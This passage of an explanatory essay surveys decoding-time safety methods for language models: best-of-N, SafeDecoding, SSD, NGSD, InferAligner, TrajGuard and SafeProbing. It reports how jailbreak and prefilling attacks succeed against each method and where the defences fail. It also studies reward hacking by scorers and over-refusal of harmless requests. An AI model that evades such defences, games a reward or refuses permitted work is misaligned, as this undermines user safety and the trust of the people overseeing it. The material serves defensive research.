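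Reweighting token by token can avoid that growth. For each partial answer, the decoder needs the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the original model might finish it:

$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid y_{1:t}\big],\qquad \pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})\,\frac{V(x,y_{1:t})}{V(x,y_{1:t-1})}$$

When the decoder multiplies these probabilities over a whole answer, the intermediate values of V cancel. The product is π*, which equals the original probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), the value of V before the first token.

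For example, the 30% could arise if the model starts with "Sure" or "Sorry" with equal probability, and 60% of its answers after "Sure" are harmful but none after "Sorry" are. V is then 3.56 for "Sure" and 7.39 for "Sorry", so the probability of "Sure" falls from 50% to 32%. Reweighting the later tokens cuts the harmful share after "Sure" from 60% to 17%. Together, these changes reduce the overall harmful share to 5.5%, the same as before.

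A decoder can't compute V exactly, because that would require averaging over every possible ending. Developers usually estimate it by letting the original model finish many partial answers and training a small network to predict the result. Some decoders predict a slightly different quantity. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), an early method of this kind, the network predicts the expected reward itself. In the example, a decoder that exponentiates this prediction would give "Sure" a probability of 23%, which is safer than the distribution that training aims for but doesn't match it.

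Small errors in V can build up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that picks uniformly among three tokens, a, b and c, and a decoder that must avoid c. The estimate of V is exact except when the latest token is a, when it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the decoder picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 tokens, the surplus of a's is about as large as ordinary chance variation, but over 10,000 tokens it is nearly five times as large as chance variation. The decoder still never produces c, so here the error distorts the style of the output without breaking the rule. In another of their examples, which is more worrying for safety, the estimate lags one token behind. It then can't distinguish between the options for the next token, and the decoder samples from the original model as if it had no guidance.

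Their remedy is to let the decoder backtrack, erasing tokens with carefully chosen probabilities, so that finished answers follow π* even when the intermediate estimates are imperfect. This takes more computation. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, count how many times a sampler must query V. The number grows in proportion to the answer's length n when the values are exact, but roughly as n² when they are only right to within a constant factor. They prove that no sampler given such approximate values can do substantially better in general. For a 500-token answer, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 250,000 queries instead of 500.

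A sampler can beat the quadratic limit if it is given a sufficiently small family of distributions that contains the target. Golowich and colleagues treat this setting as an abstract model of updating a network's weights while it answers, because the network's structure restricts which distributions it can easily learn. Their result gives a theoretical reason to expect some advantage from changing weights, but it isn't about ordinary safety fine-tuning.

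### Best-of-N with a perfect scorer

Best-of-N scores only complete answers, so it doesn't need a value for partial ones. With a perfect scorer, it returns a harmful answer only if all N samples are harmful. In the running example, best-of-4 returns a harmful answer with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, compared with 5.5% for the tilted distribution. Tilting with β ≈ 0.25 would have the same effect on this request.

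The 0.8% figure assumes that every request has a 30% chance of getting a harmful answer. If instead 30% of requests always got a harmful answer and the other 70% never did, the average would still be 30%, but best-of-4 would not reduce it. Real tasks lie somewhere in between. For example, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of a set of math problems on a single try. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

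An attacker would look for inputs that make almost all of the model's answers harmful. If 99.9% are harmful, all four samples are harmful with probability 0.999⁴, so best-of-4 fails 99.6% of the time. It would take about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one safe answer.

The tilted distribution does no better on this input if β stays at 0.5. 99.3% of its answers are also harmful, so even a model trained perfectly on this objective would fail. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the harmful share to 4.3%, but the exact rejection sampler then needs about 957 draws per answer, while a model trained to match the same distribution would need one. Training can also fall short of that distribution, particularly if the training data included nothing like this input.

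Beirami and colleagues bound how far best-of-N drifts from the original model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\;\le\;\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Here π^(N) is the distribution of the answers that best-of-N returns. Earlier papers had treated the formula as an equality. It is nearly exact when every individual answer is improbable, as with long texts, but it can also far exceed the true drift. In the running example with N = 4, the bound is 0.64 and the true drift is 0.32. As N grows, the bound rises without limit, but the true drift never exceeds log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36.

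Low drift from the reference model suggests that the model keeps its general abilities, but it is not evidence of safety by itself, because a model that stays close to a harmful reference model is still harmful.

Conversely, training can account for a decoding procedure or imitate it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove in *InfAlign* that if developers know the decoding procedure in advance, they can find the best model for it by ordinary KL-penalised training with a suitably transformed reward. One of their cases is an attacker who samples N answers and keeps the worst. Developers can also train a model to imitate the output of best-of-N, so that the extra sampling happens during training instead of each time the model answers.

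### When the scorer makes mistakes

Suppose now that the scorer passes every safe answer but also 5% of harmful ones, and that the decoder returns a random answer from those that pass. Out of all samples, 70% are safe and pass, and 1.5% are harmful and pass. The harmful share of the passing answers is 1.5 / 71.5, or 2.1%, however many the decoder draws. Iyengar gives the general formula for the probability of returning a good answer:

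$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big)$$

Here a is the probability that a sample is good and passes, and s is the probability that it passes. As N grows, S_N approaches a/s, which is 97.9% in the example.

If the decoder refuses whenever no sample passes, a larger N slightly increases the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Going from one sample to four raises that share from 1.5% to 2.1%, while refusals fall from 28.5% to 0.7%. The floor also depends on the request. On the input that makes 99.9% of answers harmful, 98% of the answers that pass the same scorer would be harmful.

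Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found such a ceiling for code, where flawed programs sometimes pass their tests. Adding more judges may not raise this ceiling much, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Majority voting lowers the ceiling when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

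Standard best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, so it depends on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of its range. Suppose one answer in a thousand is harmful but scores higher than any safe answer, and the scorer ranks all the other harmful answers below the safe ones. The probability of a harmful result is 1 − 0.999^N + 0.299^N. It falls from 30% at N = 1 to a minimum of 0.7% at N = 6, then climbs to 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. A wider search turns up more overrated answers, which is the decoding version of the problem that Lambert describes in training, called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

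The classic experiment on over-optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained weaker ones to imitate it. Optimising against the weaker models first raised the stand-in's score, the "true" reward, and then lowered it, with both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the true reward achievable at a given drift from the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in direct preference training. Over-optimisation is therefore no reason to prefer either training or decoding over the other.

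Better data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL drift. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift brings no additional gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The law fitted their experiments closely, both for best-of-N and for tilting. Those experiments measured the general quality of answers, so they don't show how fast a rare kind of harm would shrink.

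Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is for best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that its shortfall can grow with the square root of N when the reward model has errors. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that a well-chosen N is optimal if the aim is to win pairwise comparisons against the original model. They agree that a large N still leads to reward hacking, and offer a variant whose performance provably doesn't decay as N grows. Win rate is a limited measure of safety because a model can win most comparisons and still occasionally give a dangerous answer.

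### A guarantee for every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, present what sounds like a much stronger result. "Almost surely" is a mathematical term that means with probability one. In their set-up, a cost model assigns each new token a safety cost of zero or more, and each answer has a total budget d. The decoder keeps track of the remaining budget z:

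$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

Here c_t is the latest token's cost and γ is a discount factor. With a budget of 10 and γ = 1, token costs of 3, 4 and 5 reduce the budget to 7, then 3, then −2. Once the budget runs out, the decoder's objective gives the answer an infinite penalty.

In the proof, that infinity means that any policy (a rule for choosing tokens) with even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected cost. If an optimal policy with a finite expected cost exists, it must therefore stay within the budget with probability one. Ji and colleagues also assume that the costs and the model's transitions satisfy some continuity conditions, and that the model's internal states contain enough information to determine both. These assumptions let them extend the result to the critic, a small network that works on those internal states.

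The theorem therefore covers an ideal policy and a particular cost model. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, an answer containing that harm can count as safe. The ideal policy would never exceed the cost budget, but the theorem does not guarantee that a practical decoder will find that policy. Ji and colleagues' decoder, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations at a time and uses the critic to choose among them. It kept 91.04% of answers within budget on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B, which had been safety-trained. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

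### A limit on average harm

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, has the more modest goal of finding the most helpful answers whose average safety cost, over all requests, stays below a limit τ. It combines a helpfulness reward r and a safety cost c into one score, r − λc, where λ is the weight on the safety cost.

Finding λ is a one-dimensional search, because raising λ can only lower the average cost under the tilted distribution. The operator samples several answers to each of a small set of requests and estimates the average cost at different values of λ, raising λ if the estimate is above τ and lowering it if the estimate is below.

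In the earlier model, with 30% harmful answers and β = 0.5, the harmful answers could instead be the helpful ones, with r = 1 and c = 1, while safe answers score 0 on both. Tilting towards helpfulness with λ = 0 would then raise the harmful share to 76%. At λ = 1, the reward and the penalty cancel out, so the share stays at 30%. Reducing it to a limit of 5% requires a λ of about 2.05.

The limit applies only to the average, so a decoder could meet a 5% limit while giving harmful answers to the same 5% of requests every time. The calculation is exact for sampling whole answers from the tilted distribution. Best-of-N only approximates that distribution, and the researchers call λ a heuristic for token-by-token decoders. Requests in actual use may also differ from those in the calibration set.

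The researchers prove that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the number of requests and sampled answers grows. But the constants in the proof grow exponentially with the size of the rewards and costs divided by β. With rewards and costs of at most 1, β = 0.5 and a search over λ from 0 to 3, getting the sampling-error term below 0.1 would take more than 10²⁹ answers per request. The estimate may well be good with far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

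### When nobody knows the reward

All of these results start from a given reward or cost model. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask what a decoder can learn from labelled examples alone. The learner sees a number of requests, each with k sampled answers labelled good or bad. Given a new request with k fresh answers, it must pick a good one. This setup requires the original model to give a good answer with probability at least γ to essentially every request.

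Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if the set of reward functions that might be the true one has a finite "alignment dimension". To define this number, take a collection of requests, each paired with two answers. Suppose that for every way of choosing one answer from each pair, some reward function in the set rates all the chosen answers good and all the others bad. Knowing the right answer for one pair then gives no information about the rest. The alignment dimension is the size of the largest such collection.

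The method learns to compare two answers, then runs a tournament and returns the answer with the most wins. If the comparisons between good and bad answers are all correct, each good answer beats every bad one, so the winner must be good.

The more familiar approach is to learn a reward function and then pick the answer it rates highest. This can fail even on easy problems. Suppose every request has two possible answers, A and B. All the candidate reward functions rate A as good, but B may be good or bad, independently for each request. On a new request, the learned reward function can rate a bad B as good, and the decoder may then return B even when A is also among the samples. Returning A whenever it is sampled would avoid this error. Hanneke and colleagues prove such failures only for learned rewards that label answers as good or bad. Most reward models give graded scores, and whether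 the same failures must occur with those remains open.

The requirement on γ makes the 99.9% input a problem again. For an error rate of 1%, their theorem requires k = 8 samples when 70% of the original model's answers are good, and about 5,300 when only 0.1% are. The number of labelled requests that they prove sufficient grows at least with the square of k, so it is more than 400,000 times larger in the second case.

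## How well do decoding-time methods work in practice?

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared prompting, best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same family of models. The models are now outdated, but the design is still useful because best-of-N and reinforcement learning used the same scorer. In the study, 324 crowdworkers talked to an AI assistant and tried to make it say harmful things.

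### Four versions of one assistant

The assistant came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), with four versions of each:

- The plain model had one example conversation in its prompt, so that it would behave like an assistant.
- The prompted model had fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling version, a form of best-of-N, drew sixteen answers from the prompted model and kept the two that a reward model scored as least harmful.
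- The RLHF version started as the prompted model and then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the same reward model as its scorer.

Workers got a version at random and didn't know which it was. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The reward model also scored each conversation by its worst answer. The workers made 38,961 attacks in total, at least 1,151 on each version at each size.

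By the workers' ratings, rejection sampling was the hardest version to attack at every size, and the fourteen-example prompt made no discernible difference. The RLHF models did not become harder to attack with size by those ratings, but they did by the reward model's score. By that score, the 52-billion-parameter RLHF model was as hard to attack as rejection sampling, and the other versions showed no trend with size.

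The prompt's failure surprised Ganguli and colleagues because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxic output on a fixed list of inputs in their earlier work. They suggest that such a list is less adversarial than a person who can adjust to each reply.

The size trend for RLHF is weaker evidence than it looks, because training had optimised those models for the same score that showed the trend. Rejection sampling also selected answers by that score, but it led in the workers' ratings too. Those ratings are noisy. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ganguli and colleagues also say that the rejection-sampling models tended to be harmless by being evasive, and they did not measure over-refusal.

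On harm alone, best-of-16 did at least as well as reinforcement learning with the same reward model. But it required generating sixteen answers per turn and scoring them with a reward model, which Anthropic trained on the workers' choices between answers.

### SafeDecoding: a safety-tuned copy for the first two tokens

Later methods try to avoid generating so many answers by changing how individual tokens are chosen. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that when a jailbreak succeeded against Vicuna-7B, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "Sorry" and other openings of a refusal still ranked near the top. A decoder could promote these tokens if it had a way to detect when they were appropriate.

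SafeDecoding gets that information from an "expert", a copy of the model with extra safety fine-tuning. To build it, Xu and colleagues had the original model answer 36 harmful requests twice each. GPT-4 selected the clear refusals, which left at most 72 training pairs. Fine-tuning on them took less than a minute with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. Xu and colleagues used the model's own refusals so that the expert's wording would stay close to the original's.

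At each step, the decoder looks at the most probable tokens from both models and extends the two lists until they have at least five tokens in common. Only these shared tokens are candidates. The original model's list helps keep the answer useful, and the expert's list favours safe wording. The decoder then scores each candidate x:

$$P(x)=p_{\text{orig}}(x)+\alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(x)-p_{\text{orig}}(x)\big)$$

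With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the expert. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which goes past the expert in the same direction, so the decoder can be safer than the expert. Suppose a jailbreak has raised the original model's probability of "Sure" to 0.95, the expert still gives it 0.65, and "Sorry" has the remaining probability in each model. Both models would start with "Sure" if they took the most probable token. But SafeDecoding scores "Sure" at 0.95 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.05 and "Sorry" at 0.05 + 3 × 0.30 = 0.95, so the answer starts as a refusal.

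Only the first two tokens are reweighted, after which the original model continues alone. Earlier research on attacks had shown that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to help, so the opening matters most. Reweighting every token would also make answers overly cautious and require running both models throughout. With the two-token limit, generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

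The table gives Xu and colleagues' own 2024 results on Vicuna-7B. The four attacks require different access to the model. GCG uses gradients, so the attacker needs the weights, while PAIR and DeepInception only require sending prompts. AutoDAN is an automated search that doesn't use gradients.

| Test | No defence | Expert alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% |
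| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |

The attack success rates come from a keyword check that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. GPT-4's harm ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, are consistent with those rates in this case. For PAIR, the average rating fell from 4.66 to 1.22.

SafeDecoding beat its own fine-tuned expert on both safety and quality, but that expert was not a model a developer would release. It was trained only on refusals, with no harmless questions and helpful answers to balance them, and it often refused harmless requests. The experiment shows that a decoder can use crude safety training without most of its side effects, but not that it can match careful safety training.

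Llama-2-7b-chat, which had been through careful safety training, was already much harder to attack. SafeDecoding lowered the success rate of the GCG attack from 32% to 0% and that of the PAIR attack from 18% to 4%. Adding an example refusal to the prompt lowered both to 0%, but it cut the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96, while SafeDecoding cut it only to 6.07.

SafeDecoding has two weaknesses that follow from its design. It guides only the first two tokens, so the model can refuse and then agree, as it did in 31 of 250 responses. It also needs refusals to be reasonably probable already. On Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, plain harmful requests from AdvBench still succeeded 66% of the time with the defence, down from 90% without it, and the DeepInception attack succeeded every time in both cases.

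### Contrasting a safe prompt with an unsafe one

Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are more probable in one setting than in another. An earlier method, DExperts from 2021, trained a toxic model and steered away from its output. ROSE, which Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, introduced, uses one model with two system prompts instead. One prompt asks for safe answers, and a "reverse" prompt asks for the opposite. At each token, the decoder runs the model with both prompts and subtracts a multiple α of the second set of logits from the first. For a choice between refusing and helping, this gives

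$$\text{odds of refusal}=\frac{\text{odds under the safe prompt}}{(\text{odds under the reverse prompt})^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 40% with the safe prompt and 10% with the reverse prompt, and "Sure" is the only other option. The odds of "Sorry" are 2/3 and 1/9. With α = 0.5, the combined odds are (2/3) / (1/9)^0.5 = 2, which raises the probability of "Sorry" from 40% to 67%. If both prompts give the same probabilities for a harmless question, the most probable token stays the same as long as α is below 1. The method therefore has a larger effect where the two prompts disagree.

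Self-CD, another method from 2024, uses a similar contrast to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. It compares the model's output with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, then lowers the probability of tokens that the prompt makes more likely.

ROSE needs no further training, but its measured gains are modest. Zhong and colleagues report that it raised ChatGPT's safety ratings of answers from Alpaca, a weakly safety-trained model, by up to about 14 percentage points. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test, the average gain was only about one point. For example, Qwen-chat-14B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, rose from 80.8% to 81.2% in English. These tests show that ROSE can make an instruction-tuned model somewhat safer, but they don't compare it with further safety training on the same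 model. A multiple-choice test is also weak evidence of whether a model will help with a harmful request.

### A small safe model guiding a large one

SafeDecoding needs a fine-tuned copy of the full model, while *speculative safety-aware decoding* (SSD; Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a much smaller expert model. SSD builds on speculative sampling, which speeds up a large model by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one then checks all at once. The more drafted tokens the large model accepts, the more time this saves.

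In SSD, the small model that drafts tokens is also the safety expert. The decoder tracks how often the combined system accepts the small model's drafts, in blocks of seven tokens. The two models mostly agree on harmless questions, but on a harmful request the small model tends to refuse while the large one may start to help, so the acceptance rate drops. The decoder then switches from a mode that protects answer quality to one that gives the small model more influence.

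In SSD's quality mode, candidate tokens must usually rank high for both models, as in SafeDecoding, but the large model takes over if its top choices are missing. In the safety mode, a token needs to rank high for only one model, so a refusal can be chosen even if the large model gave it little probability. Unlike SafeDecoding, SSD can keep intervening throughout the answer.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng write that for less secure models such as Vicuna, SSD can be safer than fine-tuning the large model directly with Deep-Align, a supervised method that teaches a model to recover after a harmful start. SSD's small expert, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, had the same kind of training, so the claim is about which model to fine-tune and does not show that decoding works without fine-tuning.

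It also holds for only one kind of attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer as well as the prompt. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-7B.

| Attack | No defence | Deep-Align | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 68.2% | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 65.8% | 25.5% | 14.5% |
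| PAIR | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| GCG | 86% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepInception | 58% | 0% | 8% |

SSD did better on prefilling, which Deep-Align was meant to solve, but Deep-Align did better on all three jailbreaks. The settings may have favoured SSD, because Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave it stronger guidance for Vicuna than for Llama 2 but trained Deep-Align on Vicuna with its default settings. On Llama-2-7b, the two were close on prefilling. On Llama-3.1-8B, Deep-Align was ahead, with attack success rates of 0.9–2.4% against 2.5–5.9% for SSD.

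The best argument for SSD is that it preserves a model's usefulness better than Deep-Align does. Deep-Align lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81.8% to 10.3%, while SSD lowered it only to 75.2%. On Llama-2-7b, Deep-Align raised over-refusal on XSTest from 20.0% to 29.6%, while SSD raised it to 20.8%. But such a large loss in mathematics suggests that Deep-Align was a poor way to fine-tune Llama-3.1. The comparison therefore doesn't show that SSD preserves usefulness better than a developer's full safety training, which normally includes work to prevent such losses.

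Neuron Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), from Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, also trains only a small expert. Its "neuron" is a running total that the decoder keeps outside the model. At each token, the decoder measures the disagreement between the two models as

$$I_t=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|p_{\text{large}}(x)-p_{\text{expert}}(x)\big|$$

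I is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. The decoder adds I to a running total, which decays at each step. When the total reaches a threshold, the expert influences the next token and the total resets. If the large model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4 and the expert gives it 0.98, with "Sure" as the only alternative, I is 0.58. With a threshold of 1 and a total that halves at each step, three such disagreements in a row would trigger the expert, as the total rises from 0.58 to 0.87 to 1.02. A brief disagreement over style would usually decay before the total reached the threshold.

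Before the answer starts, the large model rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity and three other kinds of risk. If the combined rating is above 5, the expert's influence gets a weight of 0.9. Otherwise, it gets 0.1.

NGSD reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Vicuna from about 67% to between 4% and 8%, and of PAIR attacks from 76% to 6%. In the same prefilling tests, Shen and colleagues measured a success rate of 26–32% against SSD, well above the original 10–15%. On the newer Qwen3-8B, prefilling succeeded only 2.7% of the time without a defense, which left little room for improvement, but NGSD reduced PAIR's success rate from 26% to 8%. NGSD also lowered Qwen3's score for useful answers from 60.0% to 45.1% on FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look malicious. Shen and colleagues did not test a safety-tuned version of the large models, so their results can't show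 whether the small expert replaces that training.

### Borrowing a direction from a safety-trained model

Activation steering doesn't require a second set of token probabilities or a second model running alongside the first. *InferAligner* gets its safety from LLaMA 2 Chat through a fixed set of stored directions. To compute them, Wang and colleagues recorded LLaMA 2 Chat's activations at the last token of 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1.

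They computed similar directions from the target model itself to decide when to steer. At a chosen layer, the decoder measures how far the prompt's activation a lies along the target model's direction s. If this exceeds a cut-off, the decoder adds the donor's direction θ to the activation x at each token in a range of layers:

$$x \leftarrow x+\alpha\, g\,\theta,\qquad g=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\cdot s+b>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

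The value of b sets the cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages. If harmful prompts average 6 along s and harmless ones average 2, then b = −4, and the decoder steers any prompt above 4. It does not steer other prompts, so ordinary tasks are unaffected. Wang and colleagues set α to 4 for most models.

Wang and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and 500 jailbreak prompts that combined ten known jailbreaks with fifty harmful instructions. They compared InferAligner with two kinds of safety fine-tuning. One added a hundred safe examples to the specialist training data, and the other began the specialist training from LLaMA 2 Chat instead of the base model. Each cell gives the jailbreak success rate, then accuracy on the specialist task.

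| Model | Finance | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety step | 48.2% / 92.9% | 21.4% / 42.7% | 42.2% / 39.0% |
| 100 safe examples | 13.4% / 92.9% | 0.6% / 40.1% | 14.0% / 36.7% |
| Started from LLaMA 2 Chat | 1.0% / 93.7% | 1.4% / 40.6% | 2.6% / 36.8% |
| InferAligner | 0.2% / 92.9% | 0.0% / 42.7% | 0.0% / 39.0% |

InferAligner is the clearest case of a decoding-time method matching good safety training on the same underlying model. It allowed slightly fewer jailbreaks than the models that started from LLaMA 2 Chat and was more accurate in medicine and mathematics.

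But this result depended on LLaMA 2 Chat's safety training. When Wang and colleagues added the target model's own directions instead, harmful answers did not fall much. Subtracting them reduced harmful answers, but the replies were often vague or off the point. An operator without a safety-trained model to take directions from could use the gate alone and return a fixed refusal whenever it detects a harmful prompt. Wang and colleagues say this works about as well, which suggests that much of the measured safety comes from recognising harmful prompts.

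The gate's tests were easy. The harmful prompts used to build it and the harmful instructions used to test it both came from AdvBench. The harmless prompts used to build it came from TruthfulQA, whose general-knowledge questions are easy to tell apart from requests for crimes. The specialist tasks were plainly harmless too. Wang and colleagues did not test harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a gate that reacts to alarming words could have scored just as well.

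### Watching the answer as it forms

InferAligner checks the prompt for harm before the answer begins, but a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. Two methods from 2026 instead check the answer for harm as the model generates it.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tracks the model's activations. In the paper's measurements, the activations for a disguised prompt often looked much like those for a harmless one, but they moved towards the harmful region as the model began to write out the details. TrajGuard measures this movement in eight layers. It scores each new token by taking the distance from the activations to the centre of the harmless region and subtracting the distance to the centre of the harmful one, adjusting for each region's spread. A higher score means the answer looks more like harmful text.

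The decoder averages this score over the last eight tokens and smooths it further, so that one odd token can't pause generation. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model checks the prompt and the partial answer for harm. If it finds any, generation stops. Otherwise the score resets and the answer continues. In the main tests, the model under attack did this check.

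Across twelve jailbreaks and four models, TrajGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 52–75% to 2–10%. It added 1.5 percentage points of over-refusal on XSTest for Vicuna-7B. TrajGuard relies on its judge to limit over-refusal, which rose by 18.4 points without the judge in a separate test. Average attack success rates were 15–23% with Self-Guard, which trains a model to review its own answers, and 7–9% with Qwen3Guard, a separately trained filter. Qwen3Guard did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B. But it was given only the prompts, so these results don't show how TrajGuard compares with a filter that also reads answers.

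Liu and colleagues call TrajGuard training-free, and it doesn't change the main model's weights. But it uses 18,000 labelled instructions to locate the harmless and harmful regions, and its judge relies on existing safety training. Most attacks triggered it only after about 18 to 33 tokens, and DeepInception took 86 on average. If an operator shows text to users as the model writes it, they would already have seen that part of the answer.

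SafeProbing, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, doesn't need access to activations. It uses token probabilities instead. The idea came from jailbroken models that gave harmful help and then added a warning about it. At a random 20% of steps, the decoder takes a copy of the answer so far, adds the words "Note that this is", and checks how probable the model finds the continuation "illegal and unethical". The user never sees this test. The score is the average negative log-probability of those tokens:

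$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(d_i\mid \text{answer so far},\,d_{1:i-1})$$

Here d₁ to dₙ are the tokens of "illegal and unethical", and their probabilities are conditioned on the added words as well. If L falls below 2.0, the decoder stops and gives a fixed refusal. This cut-off corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5%, per token. During one kind of jailbreak, the lowest value of L in each answer from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.58, or about 56% per token, so the warning was a very plausible continuation.

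Checking an answer as it is generated can work much better than checking it only at the end. On Qwen2.5, the attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 73% of the time with no defense, 71% with a single check at the end, and 4% with checks during the answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the signal these checks rely on fades once the answer has moved past the harmful part.

In the main version, a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model checks the answer while the original writes it. The copy is trained to assign the warning a higher probability after harmful answers and a lower one after harmless answers. Across seven jailbreaks, this cut the average attack success rate from 69.0% to 4.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 87.7% to 1.8% on Mistral-7B.

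SafeProbing also worked without that training. In a test with three of the jailbreaks, the original models checked their own answers:

| Model | No defence | Checks without extra training | Checks with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 12.6% | 2.2% |

The untrained checks refused 23 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions on Qwen2.5 and 17 on Mistral, compared with 18 and 11 after training. Their scores also depend on the exact wording of the phrase. When "not allowed and harmful" replaced "illegal and unethical", the average score during that same jailbreak was 4.39, so a cut-off of 2.0 would miss most harmful answers.

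Without the extra training, SafeProbing needs neither a fine-tuned expert nor a safety-trained donor. However, Zhao and colleagues tested it only on models already trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear whether a base model would detect its own harmful answers as reliably.

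## Can a model correct its own unsafe answers without further training?

SafeProbing relied on a model treating a warning as a plausible continuation of its own harmful answer. A model that can recognise harm in this way might also be able to correct it. However, researchers use "self-correction" for several procedures, and success with one is not evidence that another works.

### Four procedures and one request

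In the earlier example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account without the password, and the model would begin its answer with "Sure" 60% of the time.

In the simplest procedure, the operator adds an instruction to avoid harm, such as "Please make sure your answer doesn't help anyone break the law", and the model answers once. The model has no draft to correct, so this is a prompt-only method, although the best-known study of self-correction used it.

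In answer-then-revise, the model writes a complete draft, which may begin with "Sure". Software then prompts it to make the draft harmless, and the model writes a second version with the first still in its context. The second version might be a refusal, or it might repeat the draft's instructions with a warning at the end.

Generate-judge-rewind intervenes earlier. The model writes a few words, such as "Sure, you could start", and a judge, which can be the model itself, decides whether they are harmful. If so, the software deletes them and the model tries again from the point before. (An agent can judge a planned action in the same way before taking it.)

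With longer reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps might include the fact that the neighbour hasn't agreed to this, and lead to a refusal. They might also include a way to do what the user wants.

### An ability that grows with training

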